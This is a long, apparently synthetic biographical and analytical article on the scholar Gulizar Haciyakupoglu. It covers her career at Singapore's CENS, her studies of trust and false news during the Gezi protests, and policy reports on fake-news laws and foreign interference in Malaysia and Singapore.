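# Gulizar Haciyakupoglu: from research on social media and trust to national security studies in Singapore

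## Education, posts and research areas

Gulizar Haciyakupoglu is a communications scholar who studies influence operations and online harms. She is a Senior Associate Fellow at the Centre of Excellence for National Security (CENS) in Singapore, part of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank at Nanyang Technological University. She and Weiyu Zhang examined trust during Turkey's 2013 Gezi protests in *Social Media and Trust during the Gezi Protests in Turkey* (2015). She and Anuradha Rao wrote about AI-made impersonation in *Singapore Battles Against Deepfakes, Consent, and Digital Harms in the AI Age* (2024), an article for the magazine The Diplomat. She has also written policy reports on disinformation and foreign interference.

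The terms "disinformation", "foreign interference" and "influence operation" overlap enough to cause confusion. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive. A person who passes on a false rumour in good faith spreads misinformation, so the same post can be disinformation at its source and misinformation when shared by people who believe it. An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a target audience believes or does, often by covert or deceptive means. It can work without false statements, for example when a network of fake accounts repeats true but damaging news. Foreign interference is covert, deceptive or coercive action by a foreign actor in another country's domestic affairs. Much of it, such as secretly paying a politician, has nothing to do with the media.

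A single campaign can be all of these at once. RSIS's *DRUMS 2025* (2026) summarises an example that Clint Watts of Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center gave at a CENS conference in October 2025. Storm-1516, a Russian propaganda group, often uses fabricated whistleblower stories to discredit a country. Watts also judged that China's state media, which reach a global audience, have more impact than its disinformation. A state broadcaster that speaks under its own name is trying to influence foreigners, but this is not foreign interference under the definition above. In practice the distinction is hard to apply, because a government can broadcast openly and run fake accounts at the same time.

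### Degrees and the doctorate

Haciyakupoglu took her first degree in Global and International Affairs, through a dual-diploma programme run by the State University of New York (SUNY) at Binghamton and Bogazici University in Turkey. RSIS enters the two diplomas separately in its staff list, as a BS from Binghamton and a BA from Bogazici, so they could easily be mistaken for unrelated degrees.

She was a Channel Sales Manager at IBM Turkey before she began an academic career, according to her profile at the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Sydney. (Channel sales are made through resellers and other partner firms rather than directly to customers.) She seems to have held the job between her first degree and her master's, but the profile gives no dates and its wording would also allow a later period.

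She has a master's degree in Political Communication from the University of Sheffield and a PhD from the Communications and New Media Department of the National University of Singapore (NUS). She came to national security from the study of media and politics, and none of her degrees is in security studies, although the first is in a neighbouring field.

The year of her doctorate is the hardest date in this record to establish. *Past Theses* (2020), a web page of her old department at NUS, lists her under 2011 with the title "Social Media's role in democratization and operation of democracy". That is probably not the year of her degree, because the page lists two other students under both an earlier and a later year. Jiow Hee Jhee appears under 2011 with a project on "problematic" internet gaming and under 2014 with a thesis on how parents mediate video gaming. Sanju Menon's 2012 entry gives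 only research interests, such as human-computer interaction and normative decision making, and his 2018 entry gives a thesis title.

A third case is stronger evidence because the thesis is available for comparison. The department's page lists Soon Wan Ting under 2006 with a comparative study of online political communities in Southeast Asia. Soon's doctoral thesis, *Blogging as Collective Action*, has a different title and is dated 2011. For at least some students, then, the earlier years on the page cannot be years of award. They look more like years of entry or of a first proposal, and the titles beside them look like working titles.

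If that is right, Haciyakupoglu was already at NUS by 2011, with a project on social media and democracy. The Gezi protests broke out two years later, so she cannot have planned the project around them, although the 2015 article fits the project's theme well. There is no detailed public record of what happened to the project in between. The final title of her thesis, the year of her doctorate and her supervisor's name are unknown. Zhang's co-authorship of the Gezi article is not enough to show that Zhang supervised her, though doctoral students often publish with their supervisors.

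### RSIS and CENS

RSIS began in 1996 as the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies and was renamed in 2007 after S. Rajaratnam, Singapore's first foreign minister. CENS dates from 2006 and is one of five research centres in the school, which also has three research programmes. According to RSIS's *A Review of 2025*, the school enrolled 222 master's students from 21 countries in August 2025, for degrees in strategic studies, international relations, international political economy and Asian studies.

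Researchers at CENS work on cybersecurity, disinformation, online harms, foreign interference, radicalisation and social resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand such pressures. They also study hybrid threats, in which a hostile actor combines several kinds of pressure, such as cyberattacks and economic coercion. Across these areas, they examine how new technology changes the threat. According to RSIS, the centre approaches these questions mainly from the perspective of small states and regions outside the West, with Singapore and its neighbours in mind. This emphasis differs from much of the discussion of disinformation, which concerns Russia, the United States and Europe.

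Officials are the centre's main audience. RSIS says its centres' research is meant for policy practitioners, unlike the peer-reviewed articles that the same people may write for other scholars. CENS also runs the Asia-Pacific Programme for Senior National Security Officers, which RSIS has held since 2007. The 2025 edition lasted six days and covered the risks of emerging technology, including artificial intelligence, quantum computing, biotechnology and weak points in supply chains. The annual DRUMS (disinformation, rumours, untruths, misinformation and smears) conference draws a more mixed audience. Its 230 participants in October 2025 came from government agencies, universities, the diplomatic corps and non-governmental organisations.

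RSIS is also linked to the government through its Board of Governors, which sets the school's academic and policy research objectives and approves its plans and budgets. The chairman is Tony Tan, a former president and defence minister of Singapore. Members include the permanent secretaries (the most senior civil servants) of the foreign, defence and home affairs ministries, as well as academics and business executives. Senior officials therefore help to set the aims of a school whose researchers advise officials. This may well affect which questions come up, though it does not mean that anyone dictates what a fellow concludes. A centre in this position has good reason to ask what a government should do about disinformation, and perhaps less reason to examine governments that spread it in their own countries.

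According to RSIS's *Faculty and Research*, Benjamin Ang heads CENS. He also leads RSIS's research on future issues and technology and regularly co-writes with Haciyakupoglu. Both contributed to the policy report *Cases of Foreign Interference in Asia* (2020), which has six authors, with Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman listed first. Another of the six, Dymples Leong, edited the report on the 2025 DRUMS conference with Haciyakupoglu. Ang's degrees are in law, business and information systems, and Abdul Rahman's are in business administration and from RSIS itself. Haciyakupoglu's training, by contrast, is in political communication and new media, which suits the centre's work on audiences and platforms.

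### From Research Fellow to Senior Associate Fellow

A think-tank fellowship is a different job from a university lectureship, even when the same institution offers both. In its *Career Opportunities* notices, RSIS expects assistant and associate professors to publish, to teach, supervise and examine graduate students, to give them pastoral support and to help run the school. These posts are tenured or can lead to tenure. For a Research Fellow in its Centre for Multilateralism Studies, RSIS lists only research tasks, which cover the effects of geopolitical competition on trade, on security cooperation and on the connection between the two.

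The division is not absolute. RSIS wants researchers in its Military Studies Programme to teach courses at Singapore Armed Forces schools, and it asks junior staff elsewhere to help with executive education and administration. Still, RSIS describes "think tank track researchers" as separate from its faculty, with their own career path. Haciyakupoglu's title and her place in CENS put her on the research side. The notices do not cover her post, so her exact duties can only be inferred.

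Her title has changed from Research Fellow at CENS to Senior Associate Fellow. RSIS used the first title in a profile last updated in 2023, and uses the second in its newer profile and its staff list. Neither of these has a date, but the web page with the staff list includes the Social Cohesion Research Programme, which RSIS founded in 2024, so this version of the page is from 2024 or later. The Lowy Institute calls her a Research Fellow at CENS, but its description is most likely out of date.

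RSIS does not explain in its staff list how the new title differs from Research Fellow, and it does not describe the change as a promotion. At least one other RSIS researcher holds the title: Abdul Basit, who works on militancy in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

The latest dated evidence of her work for the centre is the DRUMS conference report of July 2026, which lists her as an editor but does not give her post. Her start date at CENS is unknown. Her name on the policy report of March 2020 shows that she was writing for RSIS by then, but not when she was hired.

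### Listed interests and outside talks

RSIS and the Lowy Institute describe her research slightly differently. The newer RSIS profile lists two areas, influence operations and online harms. Online harms is a broad term for the injuries people suffer through digital services, from harassment to the circulation of intimate images without consent. The RSIS staff list is more specific and credits her with expertise in five areas: online activism, trust in cyberspace, advocacy for gender equality online, disinformation campaigns and influence operations, and the relation of the internet and communication to authority. The Lowy Institute also lists disinformation campaigns, online trust and gender equality advocacy. It leaves out activism and authority, and adds feminism in Islam, which RSIS mentions in neither place.

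Disinformation, trust and gender equality online form a stable core of Haciyakupoglu's research areas, appearing in both the staff list and the Lowy profile. The lists are not enough to show that she gradually moved from studying protest and religion to security analysis. They are undated or only loosely datable, and institutions choose labels with their own readers in mind. Feminism in Islam, for example, is a less useful heading for a national security centre than for a general foreign policy institute. RSIS also kept older themes when it changed her title, listing online activism and trust in the same entry as "Senior Associate Fellow".

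The two journals RSIS highlights in the newer profile suggest the same mixture. The Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication, which published the Gezi article, is an academic journal on how people communicate through digital technology. Defence Strategic Communications is the journal of the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (NATO StratCom) in Latvia, and its readers include military and government practitioners as well as scholars. RSIS also mentions a book she co-edited, *Gender and Security in Digital Space*.

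Haciyakupoglu has also given guest lectures and talks outside RSIS, including for her old department at NUS, NATO StratCom, UN Women (the United Nations agency for gender equality) and LIRNEasia, a think tank in Sri Lanka that works on digital policy.

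## Research on trust and false news during the Gezi protests

Haciyakupoglu wrote about the Gezi protests twice, in a short 2014 paper on false news and in the 2015 article with Zhang. Both concern people who had to act on messages they often could not check.

### The protests and the turn away from television

On 28 May 2013 about 50 environmentalists occupied Gezi Park, next to Taksim Square in central Istanbul, because the government planned to replace the park with a shopping mall. The police tried to disperse them by force the next day. Public anger at the use of force turned the sit-in into a national protest against the prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and his Justice and Development Party (AKP). The police cleared the park on 15 June, but Budak and Watts recount in *Dissecting the Spirit of Gezi* (2015) that protests and police crackdowns continued through the summer. Mercea,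 Karatas and Bastos (2018), in *Persistent Activist Communication in Occupy Gezi*, cite four deaths and as many as 7,822 injured.

Inter Press Service (2013) reported that most local television networks kept to their usual programmes, including cooking and travel shows, at the height of the violence in the park. CNN Turk showed documentaries about penguins, and "penguin media" became a nickname for the mainstream outlets, according to Ozduzen and McGarry in *Digital Traces of "Twitter Revolutions"* (2020). NTV, a leading broadcaster, later apologised for its early lack of coverage. By then, one of its satellite trucks had been wrecked and covered in graffiti in Taksim Square. The stations later began to cover the protests, but activists told Inter Press Service that many people still relied mainly on social media for information.

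### Fabricated news and how protesters checked it

Haciyakupoglu examined the drawbacks of this reliance in *Social Media and Fabricated News during the Gezi Riots* (2014), a paper for the Middle East Institute at NUS. Her evidence was mostly Turkish press coverage from June to September 2013, which she interpreted using a few works of media theory. She conducted no interviews for the paper.

To show how much protesters depended on social media, Haciyakupoglu cites a poll of 4,411 participants by KONDA, a Turkish research firm, in which 69% had heard of the protests through social media and 7% through television. KONDA's interviewers worked across Gezi Park for 30 hours on 6 and 7 June. According to KONDA's *Gezi Park Survey* (2013), another 15% heard from friends and acquaintances and 9% from news websites. The average age was 26 among those who heard through social media and 40 among those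 who heard through television.

These figures describe the people in the park, who were younger and better educated than the country as a whole. In July KONDA put similar questions to 2,629 adults in 28 provinces, whom it had chosen to represent the adult population, as it explains in KONDA's *Gezi Report*. Mercea and colleagues give the results of this national survey, and the order of the two main sources is reversed:

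| | People in the park, June 2013 | Adults across Turkey, July 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| First heard through social media | 69% | 16% |
| First heard through television | 7% | 71.3% |
| First heard through news websites | 9% | 6.4% |
| Posted about the protests on social media | 85% | 18% |

Most Turks, then, first heard of the protests from television, however late it covered them. Haciyakupoglu calls social media the prominent source of information during the protests. That is plausible for the people in the park, but the poll asked only about first news, so the 69% does not measure what they read or believed once they were there.

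Much of what protesters shared was practical information, such as where the police were, where to hide, who needed gas masks and the Wi-Fi passwords near the protest sites. Haciyakupoglu argues that the urgency of these messages, together with strong emotion, led people to pass them on before anyone had confirmed them. The number of messages made the problem worse. She uses the political theorist Jodi Dean's phrase "fantasy of abundance" to argue that as messages multiply, each is more likely to get lost and merely add to the flow. On this account, false news could spread even among people who cared about accuracy, because a warning about a police advance is most useful in its first few minutes, when it is also hardest to check.

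Haciyakupoglu divides the fabricated news into two kinds. The first was meant to provoke the protesters, mostly with pictures that were edited, old or from other countries. One picture of a crowd crossing the bridge from the Asian to the European side of Istanbul on foot, supposedly to join the protests, was actually from the 2012 Istanbul Marathon. Another item seemed to show a person run over by a tank, but the footage came from an accident abroad. There were also false reports that the police were using orange gas and live bullets, and that the supreme court would bring down the government if the protests lasted 48 hours.

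Items in the second class supported the government. Volunteer doctors had treated injured protesters in a mosque, where others had sheltered from the police. A picture then appeared of beer cans inside the mosque, with comments accusing the protesters of drinking there and of entering in their shoes. Haciyakupoglu attributes this fabricated picture to the government. Officials defended the story and promised a video of the drinking but never released one. She also describes doctored pictures of AKP rallies in which the same people appeared more than once. The announced attendance at a rally in Istanbul's Kazlicesme district was over one million, but a group of academics calculated that the site could hold at most 500,000.

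The two classes are not quite parallel, since the first depends on an item's intended effect on protesters and the second on which side it helped. The marathon picture is hard to classify. It could have come from an opponent who wanted to stir up trouble, a supporter who wanted the crowd to look bigger, or someone who mistook an old photograph for a new one, and only in the first two cases would it be disinformation. Haciyakupoglu does not trace who made the items in this class, and her examples come from a single list of 17 false stories that the news site TimeTurk published on 2 June, less than a week after the sit-in began. The examples are good evidence that such items circulated, but they cannot show how common each kind was or which side produced more.

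Protesters who doubted an item commonly reposted it with a warning that it was false, commented under it to urge the person who had shared it to take it down, or asked people on the spot what was happening. The first two responses slow the spread of a story someone has already recognised as false, but only the third produces new information, which explains why Haciyakupoglu stresses that online and street activists depended on each other. People at home could spot an edited picture or find the original of an old one, but they needed a witness to check a report about live bullets. Some users acted as self-appointed editors, correcting any false items they came across.

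Haciyakupoglu judged that this reduced the spread of false news only "to a certain degree", because there was too much material, users differed in their ability to judge it, nobody could warn every person who had shared a false story, and some of the manipulation was skilful. She has no count of how many corrections reached people who had seen the original, so the size of the effect is unknown. Her conclusion is fairly hopeful, as she describes internet-literate citizens growing more alert to fabrication and warning less experienced users. Later evidence is less encouraging. Ozduzen and McGarry studied 6,856 tweets from 2018 and 2019, when the alleged leaders of the protests faced trial, and found that opponents of the protests used fake images and videos to portray the protesters as violent. Some of the false stories had not been popular in 2013.

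### Promotion and tracking by the government

The government used social media for promotion and as a record of what its critics had written. Haciyakupoglu thinks the AKP handled social media badly at the height of the protests and then tried to catch up. The party recruited 6,000 people to help with its social media work. Its research department wrote a report on the protests that covered fabricated news and opinion leaders' posts. The report also advised party members to write original and candid tweets, avoid a parental tone with teenagers, and wait nine minutes before replying to criticism that had angered them.

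Tracking had harsher results. The police detained people, including well-known journalists, students and actors, for tweets supporting the protests, and the authorities used their archived messages as evidence. Mercea and colleagues mention 24 arrests in Izmir alone for allegedly inciting rebellion on Twitter. Twitter's speed, openness and lasting record of who wrote what helped prosecutors as well as protesters. Haciyakupoglu calls social media both poison and medicine, an image borrowed from the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak.

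Some of the paper's figures need careful reading. Haciyakupoglu cites a newspaper column for a rise in active Turkish Twitter users from 1.8 million on 29 May to more than 9.5 million on 10 June, and another press report for a total of over 15 million tweets on 31 May. The tweet total must include far more than messages about Gezi, because Budak and Watts counted only about 12 million tweets with the protest's main hashtags from 28 May to 1 August.

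### Trust in people and trust in technology

The 2014 paper does not explain how protesters decided which messages to believe. Contacting someone on the spot, for example, helps only if the protester trusts that person and can get through. Haciyakupoglu and Zhang studied this question in their article in the Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication, drawing on in-depth interviews with 21 active Gezi protesters. Such interviews use open questions and follow-ups to let people explain their reasoning in their own words.

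The article distinguishes social trust, which is trust in the person behind a piece of information, from system trust, which is trust in the technology that carries it. A protester may trust a friend but doubt that a message under the friend's name is genuine or up to date, or may trust Twitter to deliver messages unaltered but not know whether a particular sender is honest. An affordance is something that a technology's design lets users do, such as seeing who shared a message or when.

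According to the article's abstract, the two kinds of trust "were intertwined in actual practices", and affordances connected them. Affordances helped with social identification, which in social psychology means seeing oneself and others as members of the same group, and this made it easier to trust the person behind the information. People also trusted the affordances themselves to different degrees, depending on physical constraints and technological barriers. The abstract does not list these, but an overloaded mobile network, a flat battery or a blocked website are likely examples. The demand for Wi-Fi passwords that Haciyakupoglu had noted in 2014 suggests that a connection was often hard to find.

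An invented example, with no details taken from the interviews, may make the interaction clearer. A protester near Taksim Square reads on Twitter that the police have left a side street and that a doctor is treating the injured there. She does not know the sender, but two of her friends follow the account and its earlier posts include photographs from inside the park, so she takes the sender for a fellow protester. This is social trust, though all her evidence for it came through features of Twitter. She then sees that the post is forty minutes old. Her phone has been losing its connection, so she may have missed a correction. She rings a friend who lives on the street, but the call fails. She has fair reason to trust the sender but little reason to trust that her phone is showing her the latest news, so she goes to the corner to look for herself. If the post had come from an anonymous account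 with no history, a perfect connection would not have been enough for her to trust it.

Mercea and colleagues found a similar pattern in interviews with 24 people who had tweeted about Gezi on at least 20 days in June 2013. Fourteen had first learned of the occupation on Twitter, half of them from posts by friends or family. Interviewees who first heard news from friends turned to Twitter to confirm it, for example when they heard that the authorities had set fire to protesters' tents. This fits the claim that the two kinds of trust were intertwined, although the study was about why people persisted as activists and was not designed to test that claim.

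The part about group membership also has some indirect support. In *A social influence perspective on expressive political participation in Twitter* (2015), researchers at Istanbul Bilgi University found that social identity and group norms were significantly related to political expression on Twitter during the protests. But their result concerns willingness to speak, and people may tweet alongside a group without believing everything its members say.

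### What 21 interviews can show

Interviews suit the question Haciyakupoglu and Zhang asked. A log of tweets records that someone shared a message, but not that she first looked at who else followed the sender. By interviewing 21 people, researchers can establish that a way of reasoning existed, describe its steps and find some of its variations, but they cannot work out what share of protesters reasoned this way. Nor can they tell from interviews alone whether it worked, which would require comparing the messages people believed with the messages that were true. People who describe a decision from memory may also make it sound more careful than it was.

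The choice of active protesters also limits what the research can show. Budak and Watts point out that studies of this type rarely include people who stayed away, and that researchers usually arrive after a movement has begun. This makes it hard to tell whether taking part changed people, which they call influence, or whether the people who took part were different from the start, which they call selection.

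Budak and Watts used Twitter data to examine the much-praised solidarity between rival opposition parties at Gezi. Their panel consisted of 30,323 users who had retweeted members of parliament at least ten times in the 17 months before the protests. They assigned each user to the party whose members that user retweeted most, and counted users who posted a Gezi hashtag during the protests as participants. For supporters of the three main opposition parties, they estimated how likely a retweet of a politician was to favour one of the other two parties. They called this likelihood affinity and compared it before, during and after the protests.

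Budak and Watts found both selection and influence, and selection was the stronger effect. Among supporters of the BDP, a left-wing Kurdish party, future participants had shown about twice as much affinity for the other opposition parties as future non-participants before the protests started. Participation also increased this affinity. During the protests, it rose from 6% to 12% among BDP supporters who participated online and from 7% to 24% among those who had also checked in at a protest site, while it hardly changed among non-participants. Supporters of the CHP, the largest opposition party, changed little even if they took part.

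Haciyakupoglu and Zhang examined how trust "was built and maintained among the protestors", which suggests that it grew during the protests. It may have, but people who already trusted strangers with similar politics may also have been more likely to go to the park, and interviews with 21 of those who went cannot rule this out. A comparison group of sympathisers who stayed at home would help, particularly if some stayed because they did not believe what they read.

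Twitter data would not have been a good substitute for the interviews, however. As Budak and Watts acknowledge, people can retweet a message because they agree with it or just to pass on a useful fact. Using a Gezi hashtag didn't necessarily mean support either. When Budak and Watts read the tweets of 15 AKP supporters who had used Gezi hashtags, 87% were hostile to the protests, and the two researchers left AKP supporters out of their main analysis. The panel is much better than the interviews at showing who changed and when, but it has almost nothing on why a person believed a particular message.

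### Meanings of martyrdom

Haciyakupoglu returned to Turkish politics in *Explosion of Meanings* (2017), an eight-page article in the journal Middle East – Topics & Arguments. She examines how different parties in Turkey have applied the word "martyrdom" to different things for their own purposes. She argues that this has eroded the word's meaning, and questions what such talk makes seem normal or justified. She also finds it ironic that martyrdom promises a reward beyond this world while people in this world decide who receives the title. Unlike the Gezi studies, the article is not about technology or how people check information.

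## Case studies and policy surveys on disinformation and foreign interference

In March 2018, RSIS published a survey of government action against false news that Haciyakupoglu had written with four colleagues. For this and her later work on foreign interference, she relied on press reports, official statements and other researchers' findings. Her Gezi papers had been about protesters who decided for themselves what was false, but at CENS she has mostly written about what a government should do about falsehoods and covert foreign activity. An exception is her article on Malaysia, which is about a government that used the problem to protect itself.

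### A survey of measures against fake news

Haciyakupoglu wrote *Countering Fake News* (2018) with Jennifer Yang Hui, V. S. Suguna, Dymples Leong and Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman. They compared the steps governments around the world were taking against fake news, which they sorted into political, subversive, financial and entertainment categories. The motives behind these categories can overlap. For example, a website that invents stories to earn advertising money may also help a political campaign.

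The main comparison is between laws and other measures. Governments had passed or proposed laws to hold individuals and technology companies accountable for spreading fake news, and to limit the effect of bots, which are social media accounts run by software. The other measures differ mainly in timing. Before a foreseeable risk such as an election, a government can work with companies, non-governmental groups and regional bodies. Once a false story is spreading, the government needs fact-checkers and a crisis communications plan it can carry out quickly. Over the longer term, it can teach media literacy, encourage people to share information responsibly and define what technology companies must do.

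The five authors recommended combining laws with the other measures, because each has weaknesses. According to RSIS's summary of the report, they also judged that it was too early to assess what the new laws had achieved. The recommendation is therefore of limited use to a ministry with a fixed budget, which needs to know which measure to pay for first. The report has had some use as a reference work, and the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, lists it in its online library on media and disinformation.

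### The "fake news" label in Malaysia

In April 2018, about a month before a general election, Malaysia's governing coalition, Barisan Nasional (BN), introduced an Anti-Fake News Act. BN had ruled since independence, but it lost the election on 9 May to Pakatan Harapan (PH), a coalition led by Mahathir Mohamad, who had been a BN prime minister from 1981 to 2003.

In *The 'Fake News' Label and Politicisation of Malaysia's Elections*, Haciyakupoglu (2018) examined how politicians and parties distorted the information available to voters. The March survey had used "fake news" as a general name for the problem, but here she treats it as an ambiguous label that politicians use to discredit opponents and deflect criticism. She reserves "disinformation" for deliberate falsehoods.

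Her main example is 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB), a state investment fund. Prime Minister Najib Razak faced allegations that money from the fund had gone into his personal account. A deputy minister said any information about 1MDB that the government had not verified would count as fake news. BN's Act covered news, data and reports that were "wholly or partly false". If officials had applied the Act using the deputy minister's definition, they would have treated an accusation against the government as false until the government confirmed it. The investigation after the election suggested that some of the accusations were accurate.

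Haciyakupoglu found manipulation by both coalitions, but BN had more means to carry it out. BN and bodies under its influence owned much of the mainstream media. Parties also used "cyber troops", teams that try to sway opinion on social media. A woman who had led a unit of 80 for BN told the magazine Wired that she had scripted a fake video before a 2014 by-election to win over Indian voters. On the other side, a false story about Bangladeshis entering the country to vote illegally seems to have built on Mahathir's earlier claims about phantom voters.

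Politicians used accusations of foreign interference mostly to attack their rivals. When the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica became an international scandal, BN said that the firm had advised Mahathir's son personally in the 2013 election. He denied it and accused BN of trying to divert attention from its own links with the firm. Haciyakupoglu thinks this exchange added to the confusion without leading to a thorough investigation.

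The article uses English-language news reports and academic literature. Haciyakupoglu explains that she had too little time before the vote to obtain ethics approval for interviews or surveys. Her sources are suited to studying what national politicians said in public, but less so to showing what parties told voters in other languages or in private WhatsApp groups. She leaves out messages aimed at particular language communities.

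She does not try to measure how false stories affected votes, but she judges that the Act changed little. A court sentenced one Danish citizen under it, while the cases against opposition politicians, including Mahathir, remained unfinished. False messages kept circulating, such as a claim that the crown prince of Johor would pay for shoppers' groceries. The law also gave PH a campaign issue. This is good evidence that the Act did not stop false news or silence the opposition, but weaker evidence that it deterred nobody, because there is no count of the messages people would have sent without it.

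Haciyakupoglu calls the Act "already abolished" in the article's conclusion, but she reports in a footnote that BN had stalled the repeal. Parliament did not scrap the law until October 2019, according to an Al Jazeera report listed in *Anti-Fake News Act, 2017 (Republic of the Philippines)*, a reference page on similar legislation. *Beyond Legal Measures*, a study of Malaysia's response to misinformation, dates the repeal to 2020, which is probably when it took effect. The government can still use the Penal Code, the printing presses law and the communications law, according to Lim and Wilson (2024) in *Unraveling fake news in Malaysia*. They also note that officials and journalists often use "fake news" and "misinformation" interchangeably.

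Haciyakupoglu had left open how the new government would respond to criticism. In the Free Malaysia Today opinion piece *For crying out loud, please understand what's fake news* (November 2019), the writer complained that some of the Act's most vocal opponents were now calling typing and translation errors "fake news". One column is thin evidence about a whole government, but it suggests that the label stayed in use after the law was gone.

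### Separating interference from influence

If politicians can call almost any foreign contact interference, officials need a way to tell interference from ordinary diplomacy, trade and persuasion. CENS addressed this problem in two policy reports in March and April 2020. Abdul Rahman, Haciyakupoglu, Leong, Yang Hui, Benjamin Ang and Teo Yi-Ling wrote both. Ang and Teo had practised law, and Abdul Rahman had been a deputy director at Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs.

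The first report, *Cases of Foreign Interference in Asia*, covers Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Australia. Its definition of foreign interference has four elements: a foreign entity, hostile intent, deliberately covert and deceptive methods, and disruption of the target state's politics and policies. The entity need not be a state. Soft power, by contrast, works through attraction, for example through films, aid or open links between universities. States usually accept it unless someone later exploits the relationship for interference.

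Abdul Rahman and colleagues draw the same distinction within the media. States generally tolerate foreign-owned television channels, open advertising and signed opinion articles by foreigners, but not "hostile information campaigns", in which a foreign actor might use fake accounts that pose as local people. Such accounts can deceive people just by making an opinion look more popular than it is.

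The Eastern Sun, an English-language daily in Singapore, is a good test of the definition. In 1964, senior officials of a Communist intelligence service based in Hong Kong lent the businessman Aw Kow a large sum to start the paper. In return, he agreed that it would follow principles set by the foreign state. The Singapore government made the arrangement public in 1971. According to Abdul Rahman and colleagues, Aw admitted to it, and the paper closed when its editorial staff resigned.

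An intelligence service is clearly a foreign entity. The evidence of hostile intent is the government's statement that the lenders' long-term aim was to control Singapore's press. The method was covert because the lenders hid their role, and deceptive because readers had reason to think they were buying an independent local paper. If the loan and its conditions had been public, the case would look more like the foreign media ownership that many states allow.

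Disruption is the hardest element to establish. Abdul Rahman and colleagues cite no article that the lenders dictated and no policy that the newspaper changed. The Eastern Sun fits the definition only if an attempt to disrupt politics is enough. A government that wants to act early will prefer that reading, but it then has to rely heavily on intent, which outsiders can rarely observe.

The definition works less well for open threats. In 2015 the Chinese ambassador to Malaysia said in Kuala Lumpur's Chinatown that China would "not sit idly by" if anyone violated its interests or the rights of its citizens and businesses. Abdul Rahman and colleagues cite this as an example of diplomats accused of interfering, but the ambassador spoke publicly and under his own name. The definition would cover the speech if it required either secrecy or coercion, but governments would then have to decide when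 a diplomatic warning becomes coercive.

The cases also vary in how strong the public evidence is:

| Case | Alleged conduct | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Sun, Singapore, 1964–71 | Secret loan in return for editorial influence | Government statement and the owner's reported admission |
| Huang Jing, Singapore, 2017 | Academic worked with foreign intelligence operatives to influence policy | Findings of the ministry that acted against him |
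| Sam Dastyari, Australia, 2017 | Senator accepted Chinese funding and defended China's position on the South China Sea | Press investigations and his own conduct; circumstantial |
| Hong Kong protests, 2019 | The United States incited the protests | Accusations by China and in local media; not conclusively proved |
| Online criticism of Singapore, 2018 | Anonymous accounts posted during a dispute with Malaysia | A rise in comments that the government called "curious" |

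The report lists the online criticism of Singapore under hostile information campaigns, but the criticism lacks even the first element of the definition. Edwin Tong, then a senior minister of state, had told Parliament that the government did not know who owned the accounts or whether foreign actors were coordinating them. *Foreign interference in the digital age*, which the news site Vulcan Post wrote with the Ministry of Home Affairs, includes his statement. The accounts may have been foreign, but they could also have belonged to Singaporeans who disagreed with their government and wanted to stay anonymous.

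Abdul Rahman and colleagues report activists' fears that governments will use foreign interference as a pretext to suppress dissent, and they warn that using the term too broadly can harm trade and foreign relations. They also think a state can be too lax, for example by allowing foreign donations to political parties. Their main recommendation is that each state define "red lines" that foreign entities must not cross, so that both foreigners and citizens know what is allowed.

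### Countermeasures and Singapore's law

The same authors propose a five-stage response in the second report, RSIS's *Countermeasures Against Foreign Interference* (2020). The target state works out the adversary's objectives, assesses its own vulnerabilities and sets clear goals. It then forms a task force to plan a strategic response, and counters specific tactics where necessary. The authors warn that a state must watch for simultaneous attacks on several fronts without mistaking legitimate foreign activity for interference.

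An invented modern version of the Eastern Sun case shows why the order of the stages matters. A government that started with the last stage might close the paper. One that followed all five would first ask what the lender wanted. It might then find that local papers were short of money and did not have to disclose their lenders. Its goal could be to let readers know who funds their news, which would require finance officials and media regulators as well as the intelligence service. The task force might then choose a disclosure rule for all newspapers, which, unlike closing one paper, would also expose the next secret loan.

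Abdul Rahman had published some related ideas earlier, under the name Muhammad Faizal. In *Strategizing Countermeasures Against Foreign Interference in Singapore*, he advised the state to partner with companies and community organisations. He expected the threat to last as long as states' foreign policies differed.

Singapore later passed the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act (FICA) in 2021. The government introduced the bill on 13 September. According to Vulcan Post, the bill allowed the authorities to require internet companies to hand over information about suspected hostile information campaigns, remove content and block accounts. It also created a category of "politically significant persons", including parties, politicians and election candidates, who must declare foreign affiliations and report single donations of S$10,000 or more. An official appointed by the home affairs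 minister can add other people to this category if their activities are directed towards a political end and adding them is in the public interest.

One use of this power involved four members of one of Singapore's richest families, who belonged to a Chinese political advisory body. According to the commentary *As GE2025 looms, would Singaporeans know foreign interference if we see it?*, the ministry stressed that they had not done anything "egregious", so the authorities were acting on a possible vulnerability before any interference had taken place.

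The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, announced the plan for such a law in March 2019, a year before the first CENS report came out. That September he attended a conference on foreign interference tactics and countermeasures that RSIS (2019) organised. The ministry later listed both CENS reports as further reading under an interview about the threat of foreign interference, Ministry of Home Affairs' *Foreign Interference* (2021), on a web page that also announced the bill. This is evidence that officials found the reports useful for informing the public, but not that anyone drafted the law from them.

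Similar wording does not prove influence either. Vulcan Post's article contains an unsourced sentence on states meddling in each other's politics "since the dawn of history" that is almost identical to one in *Cases*. But *Cases* cites a newspaper report of a speech by Shanmugam for its version, so both sentences may come from the minister.

The government also defines the problem more broadly than the reports do. In SG101's *NE Insights on Countering Foreign Interference*, a public education document, foreign interference means activities by foreign actors that interfere in a country's politics and policies to advance the actors' own interests. This definition does not mention secrecy, deception or hostile intent. Civil society critics objected to similar breadth in FICA. We, The Citizens' *Reflecting on foreign influence operations, FICA and what to do* recounts its writer's earlier argument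 that the law was too broad and concentrated power in one place. This criticism of FICA, which does not concern the CENS reports, shows why their narrower definition matters.

### Taiwan, social credit and investment screening

Haciyakupoglu also co-wrote two book chapters on China's operations against Taiwan, both listed in RSIS's *Dr Gulizar Haciyakupoglu*. She wrote "Civilians in the Information Operations Battlefront" with Ang for the 2019 book *DRUMS*, and the 2021 chapter "China's Political Warfare in Taiwan" with Michael Raska for a book on hybrid warfare. Political warfare usually means using political, economic and other means short of open combat to weaken an opponent, so the term covers more than information. *Cases* also discusses Taiwan, citing as evidence a 2018 briefing in which Taiwan's National Security Bureau told legislators that China was using disinformation to interfere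 in elections.

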